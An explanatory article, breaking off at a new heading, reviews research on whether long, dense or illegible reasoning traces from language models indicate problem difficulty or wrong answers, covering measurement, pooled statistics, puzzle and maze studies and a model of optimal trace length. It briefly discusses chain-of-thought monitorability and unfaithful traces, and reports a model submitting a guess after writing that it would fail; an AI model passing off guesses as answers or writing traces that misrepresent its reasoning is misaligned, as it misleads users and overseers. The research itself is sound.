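# Long, dense and cryptic output from language models as a sign of problem difficulty and unreliable reasoning

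## Length, density, legibility and difficulty, and how each is measured

Large language models often write more when a problem is hard, and some of what they write is compressed or difficult to follow. Users and researchers tend to conclude from such text that the problem was hard and that the answer is unreliable. The conclusion about difficulty often goes unstated. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) points to an implicit assumption in research on reasoning that easy problems will produce short working and hard problems long working. Some measurements support the conclusion about reliability. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), longer responses were associated with lower accuracy, though it remained unclear whether the models wrote more because the questions were hard or whether the extra text introduced errors.

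Testing either conclusion requires careful measurement. "Long", "dense" and "illegible" describe different properties, and a problem can be "hard" in one sense but not in another. Length and error can also be correlated across a mix of easy and hard problems even when they are not correlated among equally hard ones.

### What a reasoning model writes

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the length of a text usually means its number of tokens. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to these probabilities. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) notes that two attempts at the same problem can therefore reach different answers. The attempts can also differ greatly in length.

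A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate working before it answers. The working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and the text addressed to the user is the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes the traces of DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can read. A typical trace restates the goal, breaks the problem into parts and reaches a first solution, then re-examines that solution, sometimes many times. Words such as "wait" or "alternatively" often introduce the re-examination. Researchers count these and other expressions of doubt, such as "maybe" and "let me reconsider", which are known as hedge markers. Whether the trace faithfully records how the model reached its answer is far from settled, as John Pavlus writes in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

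Developers train such models largely through outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the text that led to a correct result more likely, regardless of how clear it is. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a preliminary version of DeepSeek-R1, learned to reason from rewards for accuracy and for a fixed output format. According to Marjanović and colleagues, its responses grew longer and its results improved during training, but its text was hard to read and switched between languages. For the finished model, DeepSeek added training on traces corrected by human annotators and a reward for not mixing languages. Developers can also encourage shorter text with a length penalty, which deducts from the reward for each token written. The length and readability of a trace therefore depend on the model's training as well as on the problem.

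People outside the company that makes a model often cannot see its trace. According to Anthropic's developer page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace of a Claude model. The user gets either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, and pays for the full hidden text in both cases. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which the developer can request a summary and also receives the exact number of reasoning tokens. Google also offers summaries of its Gemini models' thoughts. An outside evaluator may therefore know how long a trace was but be unable to judge whether it was dense or legible. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) left commercial models out of its comparison for this reason, and much of the detailed evidence on traces comes from models with open weights.

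### Long, dense and illegible text

Suppose a model has to find out why an online shop charged a customer twice. A long and clear trace (all three versions here are invented) might read:

The first payment request timed out, so the shop's program sent it again. But a timeout only means that no reply came back in time, so the bank may still have received the first request. If it did, it charged the card twice. The program should put the same reference number on both requests so that the bank can recognise the second as a repeat.

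A short and dense trace might read:

> Timeout-retry double charge; idempotency-key the request.

And an illegible one:

> Card twice but lantern, reply late so so gather; key between them harbour, fix.

The dense version contains most of the content of the long one in six words. A programmer who knows that an idempotency key is a reference number for spotting repeats can work it out slowly, but other readers will need help. Even an expert can only guess at the argument in the last version from a few recognisable words. Illegible text can be any length, and long text can also be dense, so none of these properties can be used to measure another.

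Length is the easiest to measure, but differences between tokenizers and limits on output can distort comparisons. Each model has its own tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, so the same sentence can yield different counts in two models. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, uses each model's own tokenizer and compares relative changes within a system, whereas Roytburg and colleagues count every model's text with the same tool. Mallappa cuts off every attempt at 8,192 tokens and marks the unfinished ones wrong when reporting accuracy, so the longest attempts count as wrong because they were cut off. Mallappa drops these attempts before testing whether length predicts errors.

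A token count is also a poor measure of how much content a text has. Roytburg and colleagues point out that a trace can be long because it is repetitive. To measure this, they convert each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and report the share of sentences that nearly duplicate an earlier one.

Density has no standard measure. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) measures features that psychologists have linked to slow or effortful reading, including pairs of neighbouring words that never occur in a reference collection of text, long distances between grammatically connected words, stacks of three or more nouns, and nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"). These measures are proxies for density because they reflect reading difficulty, and a text can score high on them without containing much information. The paper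 applies them to conversations, coding sessions and essays, where the reader is the user, so its results mainly concern the density of final answers.

The most explicit definition of legibility comes from Google DeepMind. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines it as whether a person with the user's language skills can follow the trace without outside help. A language model scores each trace from 0 for gibberish to 4 for text that is easy to follow throughout. A trace in a different language from the question scores low even if it is clearly written. A trace that wanders or pursues a wrong idea can still score 4, because the scale does not assess the quality of the reasoning. A separate score, called coverage, measures whether the trace contains every step needed to reach the answer.

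Emmons and colleagues score only traces that led to correct answers on difficult tasks. They reason that a model given a task beyond its ability can become confused and write poorly as a result. This restriction suits their purpose of tracking how readable successful reasoning is, but it means that their scores cannot show whether illegible traces go with wrong answers. Other definitions make correctness part of legibility. The instructions for judging comprehensibility in *Ring-Zero* (2026) count incorrect intermediate results against a trace, so a trace with mistakes will tend to look less comprehensible even if it is clearly written.

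In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reported on legibility but defined it differently, according to an audit of their published reports by Davies and Bearman (2026) in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. The audit focuses on monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect what a model is doing from the text it writes. Readable language is one of Davies and Bearman's five conditions for monitorability. Another is faithfulness, because a readable trace can still misrepresent the computation behind the answer.

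### Measures of difficulty

Some studies measure a problem's difficulty by the number of steps it requires. Others use the time people need to solve it, or expert ratings, such as the levels from 1 to 5 in MATH, a widely used set of competition mathematics problems. The other common measure is the share of models that fail to solve the problem.

Researchers often refine that last measure with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In its simplest form, which *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) sets out for language models, the chance that a model of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is

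P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A model whose ability (θ) equals the question's difficulty (b) has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. The chance is 88 percent if ability exceeds difficulty by 2, and 12 percent if it falls short by 2. The method finds the values of θ and b that best fit a table of which models answered which questions correctly.

These measures of difficulty agree only partly. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated difficulty from the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets and compared these estimates with human-based measures. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model-based difficulty at 0.49 on grade-school word problems and at −0.08 on MATH. Expert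 ratings did somewhat better in *RIDE* (2025), where the human-rated difficulty of competition problems correlated with models' accuracy at about −0.52. The negative sign is expected, since models should be less accurate on harder problems, but the two orderings still differ considerably.

Counting the steps in a solution doesn't show how hard each step is. Adding up forty numbers takes many easy steps, while a short proof may require one idea that few people find. The time people spend on a problem depends on their persistence, so a hard problem can have a short time because someone gave up early. Difficulty ratings made for students can mislead when applied to models, since questions that are hard for people may be trivial for models. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) calls this gap the "Curse of Knowledge". Conversely, Kordi and colleagues give counting as an example of a task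 that people find easy and models can get wrong. Model failure rates avoid this mismatch, but they depend on which models were tested. They also make the finding that models fail more often on hard problems circular, because "hard" is then defined by model failure.

### AUROC

Researchers commonly measure how well a score predicts correct answers with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

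The score can be anything that ranks attempts, including their length. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem, and the score ranks shorter attempts higher. The two right attempts take 800 and 1,500 tokens, and the two wrong ones take 1,200 and 3,000. Pairing each right attempt with each wrong one gives four pairs. The score ranks the right attempt higher in every pair except the one with 1,500 and 1,200 tokens, so its AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

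### Why pooled comparisons mislead

Now take 200 problems with one attempt at each. Right and wrong attempts are equally long within each group.

| Problems | Tokens per attempt | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 1,000 | 90 | 10 |
| 100 hard | 10,000 | 30 | 70 |

Length doesn't predict correctness among the easy problems or among the hard ones, because all attempts within each group have the same length. But across both groups, the 120 right answers average (90 × 1,000 + 30 × 10,000) / 120 = 3,250 tokens, and the 80 wrong answers average (10 × 1,000 + 70 × 10,000) / 80 = 8,875, almost three times as many. The AUROC for "shorter is better" is 0.5 within each group and 0.81 for the two combined.

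The whole effect comes from difficulty, which makes attempts longer and also makes them fail. Real data show the same pattern. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to have longer traces across three datasets, and that responses to MATH problems got longer as the difficulty level rose. Difficulty could therefore explain some or all of the difference in length between right and wrong answers.

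A trend across groups can disappear, or even reverse, inside every group. This is Simpson's paradox, named after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951 (*When Numbers Mislead Us*, 2025). *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports an example in models working in different languages. The correlation between a model's confidence and its reliance on its written reasoning was −0.97 across languages, but −0.01 among items within a language.

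Pooling can also hide a real relation. In Wang's data on people solving visual puzzles, those who solved a given puzzle had spent longer on it than those who failed. Across puzzles, however, shorter times went with more success, because easy puzzles took less time and were solved more often. The two tendencies nearly cancelled, so time seemed almost unrelated to success in the pooled data.

The pooled figure is still useful to someone who sees a single answer and knows nothing about the problem. In the example above, a 10,000-token attempt is wrong 70 percent of the time and a 1,000-token attempt 10 percent. Length is a clue to difficulty there, but it doesn't help in choosing between two attempts at the same problem. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, treat estimating difficulty and choosing between attempts as separate prediction targets and measure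 each on its own.

Choosing between attempts calls for a within-problem comparison, which holds difficulty fixed by comparing attempts at the same problem. Researchers may compute an AUROC for each problem and average the results, as Zhou and colleagues do, or express each attempt's length relative to other attempts at the same question, as *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) does. Pooling attempts from different problems does not hold difficulty fixed, however many attempts are collected. With 200 problems and ten attempts at each, five right and five wrong, a right attempt can be paired with a wrong one in a million ways, but only 5,000 of those pairs come from the same problem.

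Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem excludes any problem that the model always or never solves. Mallappa sampled 16 attempts per problem from a small model, and only 31 of 200 competition problems and 96 of 300 grade-school problems had both right and wrong finished attempts. Within-problem results therefore describe problems near the edge of a model's ability. They also don't show whether attempts go wrong because they run long, or run long because they went wrong early and the model kept searching.

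## Do models write more when a problem is harder?

On average, models write more when a problem is harder, as long as they can solve it. How closely length follows difficulty depends on how difficulty is measured and on whether researchers compare single attempts or averages over many. On the hardest problems, several models start to write less.

### Length and the time people take

Wang compared trace length with the time people needed for the same problems. The data came from de Varda and colleagues, who had reported in 2025 that reasoning models tend to write longer traces on problems that take people longer. The main task, H-ARC, consists of 400 visual puzzles. From a few pairs of coloured grids, the solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The data include 4,091 human attempts and attempts by six open-weight reasoning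 models, among them DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model, served as a baseline.

The rank correlation between trace length and human time was between 0.16 and 0.30 for the five reasoning models with enough scored attempts, and −0.05 for DeepSeek-V3. Even the highest is modest. If length and time follow a bell-shaped joint distribution, a correlation of 0.30 means that about 60 percent of the time, the longer of two traces belongs to the puzzle that takes people longer. A correlation of 0.16 gives 55 percent, and chance would give 50 percent.

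A model could match the human ordering of puzzles and still differ from people in which attempts run long. To compare them on this, Wang computes a "d-ratio" for people and for each model:

d = (mean log length of wrong attempts − mean log length of right attempts) / s

Length is in seconds for people and in tokens for models, and s is the standard deviation of log length within the two groups of attempts. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so the same formula works for both units. Suppose a model's wrong attempts typically run to 4,000 tokens and its right ones to 1,000. The difference in natural logarithms is ln 4, or 1.39. If s is 0.7, dividing by it gives a d-ratio of about 2. A positive value means that wrong attempts are longer.

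On H-ARC, the d-ratio was −0.10 for people and between 1.47 and 3.13 for the four models with the most data. Across the models as a group, wrong traces were about 2.2 times as long as right ones. Part of this gap comes from difficulty, so Wang also compared attempts at the same puzzle. People who solved it had spent about 27 percent longer than those who failed, while models that solved it had written about 21 percent less than those that failed.

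People's grid edits help explain the human result. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had 79. Some people evidently stopped after little work, which shortens the average human failure, while others kept going and still failed. The models' failures tended to be long. Compared with successes of equal length, they also contained 0.43 more hedge markers per 1,000 characters.

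Wang's evidence for this contrast is weaker than the d-ratios suggest. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the same-puzzle comparison is between different models and cannot show how one model's right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle differ. The pattern recurred in INTUIT, a set of physical and social judgements about short stories, but was less clear in Cortes, a set of two-choice questions about relations. In Cortes, right answers had longer traces than wrong ones when Wang analysed the models alone, but shorter traces when the analysis included the human data. Each model also made only five to eight errors on Cortes, too few to establish whether right or wrong answers had longer traces.

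### Length and the share of models that fail

Length follows difficulty more closely when difficulty is measured by how often other models fail. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC. Most of the eight were not reasoning models, and length here means the length of the whole response. For each model, a problem's difficulty was the share of the other seven models that failed it, so the model's own failures didn't affect the difficulty that its response length was used to predict.

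The average rank correlation between length and difficulty was 0.573 on HARP and 0.489 on E2H-AMC. On the same assumption as before, the longer of two responses belongs to the harder problem in roughly two pairs out of three. Length tracked difficulty better than the models' own ratings of each problem from 1 to 5, which correlated with difficulty at 0.466 and 0.390, although that test covered fewer models. Length also did much better than the average uncertainty of the model's next-token probabilities, which correlated at 0.236 and 0.262. Length and difficulty were also positively correlated in smaller tests on reading comprehension, logical deduction and general knowledge.

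These correlations look stronger given the limits of the difficulty measure. Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four and ranked the problems by each group's failures. The two rankings correlated at 0.849 on E2H-AMC but only 0.519 on HARP. On HARP, the length of one model's response predicted difficulty about as well as one group's failures predicted the other's.

Model failure also matched the human-based difficulty labels only partly, with correlations of 0.354 on HARP and 0.535 on E2H-AMC. That may be one reason Wang's correlations with human time are lower, although the tasks and models also differ.

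Bao and colleagues found that when a model answered two problems correctly, it still tended to write more on the one that other models found harder. The correlation between length and difficulty averaged 0.535 across both collections for correctly answered problems, so difficulty doesn't affect length only by making the model fail. For wrongly answered problems, the correlation averaged only 0.211. Some weakening is expected, because the problems a model fails are mostly hard and differ less in difficulty, but some failed attempts also end early.

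### Adding steps to a question

Comparing different problems leaves many things uncontrolled, including topic, wording and the kind of answer required. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, made the same question progressively longer instead. They begin with a hypothesis about how an ideal reasoning model would behave, which they call the compute law:

C(x) ≈ α · κ(x)

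Here κ(x) is the smallest number of elementary steps needed to solve question x, C(x) is the model's average trace length on it, and α is a constant for that model. Doubling the number of steps should double the length.

Nobody can compute κ for most real questions, because that would require proving that no shorter solution exists. The researchers therefore test two consequences of the law. A question that needs more steps should get a longer trace. Two unrelated questions asked together should take about as many tokens as the same questions take in total when asked separately.

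To test the effect of extra steps, they wrote 40 questions in mathematics, science, language and code, each in 30 versions. Version 1 of a question might require applying an update rule to a matrix once, and version 30 thirty times. Ten reasoning models made eight attempts at every version. Over all four subjects together, the rank correlation between version number and average trace length ranged from 0.875 to 0.995 across the models. The smallest DeepSeek model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had the lowest correlation. Its traces hardly lengthened with extra steps on the code questions (0.151) and tended to get shorter on the language questions (−0.346).

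Much of the difference between these correlations near 1 and Wang's 0.16 to 0.30 comes from Zhang and colleagues averaging the lengths over 40 questions and eight attempts before computing the correlation. This removes most of the variation between individual traces. Also, only the number of repetitions changes within each series. Wang's figures are a better guide for someone looking at one trace for one unfamiliar problem, who can't average over many traces or compare problems that differ in only one way.

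The models did much worse at the second test. Zhang and colleagues made 250 joint questions, each combining two MATH questions from different subjects, such as algebra and geometry. They compared the length of the trace for each joint question with the total length of the traces for its two parts asked separately. The lengths differed by an average of 32 to 53 percent of that total, depending on the model. If two questions took 10,000 tokens separately, the trace for the joint question would typically be several thousand tokens longer or shorter.

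In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a summation question, a squaring question, and a question that combined them ("sum, then square"). It used about 300 more tokens on the squaring question than on the combined one, and was less accurate on the squaring question. The combined question includes the squaring, so it cannot require fewer steps. One example is little evidence of how often such reversals happen, but it shows that a model can write a longer trace for the easier of two questions, even when there is no doubt which is easier.

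Training can make length track the number of steps more closely. Zhang and colleagues trained four models further on correct traces, chosen so that the length for a joint question was roughly the sum of the lengths for the two questions it combined. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average discrepancy fell from 53 to 31 percent, and the correlation on code questions rose from 0.151 to 0.914. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 47.6 to 52.4 percent, compared with 49.3 percent after training on correct traces chosen at random. A weak relation between length and difficulty in one model may therefore reflect its training and need not hold in other models.

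### Where traces get shorter again

The best-known evidence that models can write less as problems get harder comes from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles of increasing size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

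As the puzzles grew, the traces at first lengthened in proportion while accuracy slowly fell. Beyond a certain size, which differed between models, accuracy dropped to nearly zero. Close to that point the traces began to shorten, even though most were well below the limit of 64,000 tokens. They shortened most in o3-mini and less in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues took this shortening as a sign of a fundamental limit on how these models scale their reasoning.

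Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that flaws in the puzzles partly explained the models' failures. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but the study scored these cases as failures. This affects how to interpret trace length as well as accuracy, because a short trace is a sensible response to an impossible puzzle.

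Lawsen also argued that models shortened their Tower of Hanoi answers because full lists of moves are long. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they were mostly right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens.

The arithmetic only partly supports this objection. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the list of moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so the 64,000-token limit should matter only from about 13 disks. Most models had collapsed before 9 disks, for which the list takes about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that models collapse well before the limit should matter, and suggests that they misjudge how much room they have.

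Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in an appendix to *The Illusion of Thinking*. In Tower of Hanoi, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks, and within the first 100 or so of about 1,000 with 10 disks. A model that knew the solution and cut the list short would have made correct moves up to the cut. On River Crossing, the researchers limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs and noted that most models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves. These replies address accuracy but don't explain why the traces became shorter, since a model might leave moves out of its reasoning whether or not it could have found them.

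Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, came closer to testing this. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached, so no single answer had to be long. Total length still fell from 8 disks upwards. Part of that fall is an artefact, because a run that fails on the first request ends there and uses few tokens. But the average length per request also rose while the model could solve the puzzle and fell once it couldn't. Limits on output therefore don't fully explain the shortening, at least for this one model, with ten attempts at each puzzle size.

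Output sometimes stayed long even when the model failed. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of the model take turns on the same puzzle. The pair began to struggle at 4 disks, but token use stayed high. In most trials, the two copies made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

Their River Crossing results show that a puzzle's size can be a misleading measure of its difficulty. They used only solvable cases, with up to 100 pairs. Gemini reliably solved the case with 100 pairs and a four-person boat without unusually long traces, even though it takes up to 200 moves. Its traces were longest and its success rates lowest with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where the rules leave very few workable moves. Within this puzzle, trace length was much more closely related to how hard the solution was to find than to the number of moves.

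#### Unsolved mathematics

The Apple experiments used models from early 2025, and newer models can solve much harder problems. Research mathematics can test how these newer models behave on problems they can't solve. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 113 problems, most of them unsolved, whose answers a program can check. The researchers sorted the problems into four levels by their own judgement. Level 0 contains ten problems that are already solved. Level 1 problems seem within reach of known techniques, level 2 problems need significant new ideas, and solving a level 3 problem would be a major breakthrough. Each model generally had one attempt per problem.

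The average number of tokens in failed attempts was as follows:

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101,700 | 81,900 | 81,600 | 73,900 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79,100 | 63,500 | 61,800 | 54,800 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31,300 | 24,300 | 22,100 | 19,900 |
| GLM 5.1 | 65,600 | 67,900 | 59,500 | 59,400 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60,900 | 53,700 | 60,600 | 64,100 |

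Failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 were 27 percent shorter at level 3 than at level 0, and those by DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro shrank by similar or larger proportions. The length of GLM 5.1's failed attempts changed little, and Kimi K2.6's were slightly longer at level 3. For Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini, the largest drop came between levels 0 and 1. That drop is the least certain, because each of the three models solved three of the ten level 0 problems, leaving only seven failed attempts to average. Between levels 1 and 3 the declines were smaller, ranging from 10 percent for Claude to 18 percent for Gemini.

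Changes of strategy became more frequent as the problems got harder. Wang, Motwani and colleagues searched the traces of three open-weight models for keywords that signal a switch. From level 0 to level 3, the rate per 1,000 tokens rose from 1.16 to 1.81 in DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 1.04 to 3.00 in GLM 5.1 and from 1.45 to 3.41 in Kimi K2.6. Although DeepSeek's traces were shorter at level 3, multiplying the rates by the average lengths still gives an increase from roughly 73 switches per problem to 99.

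The researchers suggest that models drop lines of reasoning sooner on harder problems and spend less effort overall. Some traces fit this explanation. In one failed attempt at a problem whose difficulty level is not given in the trace, DeepSeek V4 Pro tried several formulas, wrote "I'm going to fail. But I must output something", and submitted a guess. Repetitive loops occurred in at most 1 percent of the three models' responses. But the researchers could not count strategy switches in Claude or Gemini, whose full traces are hidden. Kimi K2.6 switched strategy most often but did not write less, so frequent switching alone does not make an attempt short.

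### What a correlation across problems leaves open

As problems get harder, models often write more while they can still solve some of them, and several models write less once they can solve almost none. GPT 5.4 Pro shows this pattern on the mathematics problems, averaging 34,900 tokens at level 0, 51,200 at level 1, 40,900 at level 2 and 26,900 at level 3 across right and wrong attempts. The difficulty at which length peaks depends on the model and the task, and Kimi K2.6 shows no clear fall.

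A single correlation can hide such a hump. If most problems in a test are on the rising side, length and difficulty will correlate positively, and adding many impossible problems will weaken or reverse the correlation even if the model stays the same. A short trace is also ambiguous, because the problem may be trivial for the model or the model may have stopped early. A correct answer removes much of this ambiguity, which fits Bao and colleagues' finding that length tracks difficulty better among correct answers.

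The correlation also doesn't show why a problem takes longer. A trace may be long because the solution has many routine steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi with many disks, or because the model tried many routes before it found a short solution, as in River Crossing with five pairs. To separate the two causes, researchers need tasks such as mazes, in which they can set the number of steps and the amount of searching independently.

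The extra text may not be useful. Critics of de Varda and colleagues raised this point about the correlation between how much models write and how long people take. Wang, Vankov and colleagues (2026) found that increasing models' reasoning effort barely changed accuracy on five of six tasks. De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation still needs explaining. Both positions can be right, since a model may write more on problems that people find hard without gaining much from the extra text.

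Zhang and colleagues' "accuracy law" shows how longer traces can be wrong more often simply because the problems need more steps. Suppose that each step succeeds independently with a probability of 99 percent, and that one mistake spoils the answer. A task of 10 steps then succeeds 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰), and a task of 100 steps 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the model writes the same amount for each step, its traces for the second task are ten times as long and far more often wrong. Every token in them is still necessary, and cutting them short would cause more failures.

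## Theory and experiments in which the required number of steps is known

For a maze, a long sum or a puzzle with a known shortest solution, an experimenter can count the operations a given method needs and compare that count with the number of tokens a model writes. This measure of difficulty doesn't depend on how well people or models do on the problem, and it lets the experimenter see when a trace is longer than it needs to be.

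However, the number of steps a problem requires depends on the method. Someone who adds one number at a time needs 30 steps for a sum with 30 additions, while someone who can do five additions at once needs six. Maze experiments avoid this complication if the model learns only one particular search method.

### Mazes with a known amount of searching

*Performative Thinking?* measures the difficulty of a maze by the number of operations that A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, needs to solve it. A* keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored. For each cell it stores g, the number of moves from the start, and h, an estimate of the moves remaining. Here h is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The algorithm repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest g + h and adds its new neighbours to the list, until it reaches the goal.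 The number of operations therefore includes those spent on dead ends as well as those on the final path.

The researchers recorded every operation as a line of text. A "create" line means that A* added a cell to the list, and a "close" line means that it explored one. Each line also gives the cell's coordinates and its values of g and h. In their example, the goal is four moves from the start with no walls in between. The trace begins "close 18 11 c0 c4", meaning that A* explored cell (18, 11), which is zero moves from the start and an estimated four from the goal. The trace contains 17 "create" lines and 8 "close" lines, so A* needed 25 operations to find a path of four moves.

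They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to write such traces followed by the path. It had about 380 million parameters, which started from random values, and it was trained only on mazes. The training set contained 500,000 mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, generated by Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. The model gave a correct path for 80 percent of 1,000 new mazes of this kind.

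On these familiar mazes, the model's traces tended to be longer when A* needed more operations. This relation disappeared on mazes with randomly scattered walls, which can contain loops. The researchers report the same for cave-like mazes carved out by a random walk.

The model failed most clearly on 100 grids with no obstacles between start and goal, finding a valid path in only 5 of them. On some of the easiest, it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. The open area in these grids measures 22 by 22 cells, so even a search that created and closed all 484 cells would take fewer than 1,000 lines of five symbols each, or about 5,000 tokens. The longest traces were thus more than six times as long as the worst case for A*.

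The researchers conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem lies from the training data rather than on how much computation it requires. They attribute the match on familiar mazes to approximate recall. The open grids are good evidence that trace length does not depend on required computation, because they are simple but unlike anything in the training set, and the model wrote far too much on some of them.

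The claim that trace length reflects distance from the training data is less secure. The researchers did not measure that distance or show that traces lengthen steadily as it grows. They plot length against operations but give no correlation coefficients. Failure could also explain much of the result, since a search that has gone wrong has no natural stopping point. In Bao and colleagues' data, too, length was a poorer guide to difficulty when answers were wrong. Restricting the comparison to unfamiliar mazes that the model solved would help separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of failure.

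### Why a middle length can be best

The maze model had one correct trace to copy for each problem, but most problems can be solved in a few large steps or many small ones. In *When More Is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask which choice is most likely to give a correct answer. In their theory, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' accuracy law, the chance of getting a step right can depend on how much work the model does in that step.

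Their basic case is a sum with T additions, which the model works through in N equal steps. At each step it has to do two things correctly:

- It has to write down the right sub-question, such as "2 + 1 =". It gets this wrong with probability T/C, where C stands for the largest task that the model's training covered. Longer sums make it easier to lose track of what comes next.
- It has to answer the sub-question. Each step contains T/N additions, and the answer is wrong with probability T/(NM). M is the model's ability, measured as the number of additions at which a single step would always fail.

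The answer is right only if every step is right, so the accuracy is

A(N) = α · [(1 − T/C) · (1 − T/(NM))]^N

The constant α doesn't depend on N, so it raises or lowers the whole curve without moving its peak.

Taking logarithms separates the two effects of adding steps:

ln A(N) = ln α + N · ln(1 − T/C) + N · ln(1 − T/(NM))

The second term falls in a straight line as N grows, because each new step is another chance to write down the wrong sub-question. The third term rises, because smaller steps are easier to answer, but it levels off and never exceeds −T/M. At first, an extra step raises the third term more than it lowers the second, so accuracy improves. Once the third term has levelled off, the second keeps falling, and accuracy falls towards zero. Plotted against N, accuracy forms an upside-down U.

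When the error rates are small, ln(1 − x) is close to −x − x²/2. Substituting this, and dropping the negligible squared term for T/C, gives

ln A(N) ≈ ln α − T/M − NT/C − T²/(2NM²)

Only the last two terms depend on N. Their sum is highest when T/C = T²/(2N²M²), so the best number of steps is approximately

N* ≈ √(TC/2) / M

The exact solution in Wu and colleagues' proof is N* = TZ/(M(Z + 1)), where Z = W₋₁(−(1 − T/C)/e). The constant e is the base of natural logarithms, and W₋₁ is the lower branch of the Lambert function, which recovers w from w·eʷ.

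In an example with invented values, a sum has T = 30 additions and a model has M = 40, C = 3,000 and α = 1. The model has a 1 percent chance of writing down the wrong sub-question at each step.

| Steps (N) | Additions per step | Chance that one step's answer is right | Chance that the final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 15 | 62.5% | 38% |
| 3 | 10 | 75% | 41% |
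| 6 | 5 | 87.5% | 42% |
| 10 | 3 | 92.5% | 41% |
| 15 | 2 | 95% | 40% |
| 30 | 1 | 97.5% | 35% |

Six steps are best. With 30 steps, each answer is more reliable, but the chance of writing all 30 sub-questions correctly is 0.99³⁰, or 74 percent, compared with 94 percent for six.

Harder tasks have a longer best trace. Doubling the sum to 60 additions raises the best number of steps from about six to between eight and nine. The best number of additions per step also rises, from about five to seven, so the best length increases by less than half. Under Zhang and colleagues' compute law, it would double. The best trace is shorter for a more able model. For the original sum, doubling M to 80 halves the best number of steps to three and raises accuracy to 65 percent.

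The simple formula probably understates the benefit of small steps. The expected number of wrong sub-answers is N · T/(NM) = T/M, however finely the model divides the sum, so accuracy can never exceed e^(−T/M), which is 47 percent in the example. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the training error on sub-answers was about 10,000 times higher for steps of twelve additions than for steps of one, whereas the formula implies that it would be twelve times higher. Wu and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if error rates fall with diminishing returns as steps get smaller, accuracy still falls to zero for very long traces, and a lower bound on the best length still rises with difficulty and falls with ability.

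#### Tests of the inverted U

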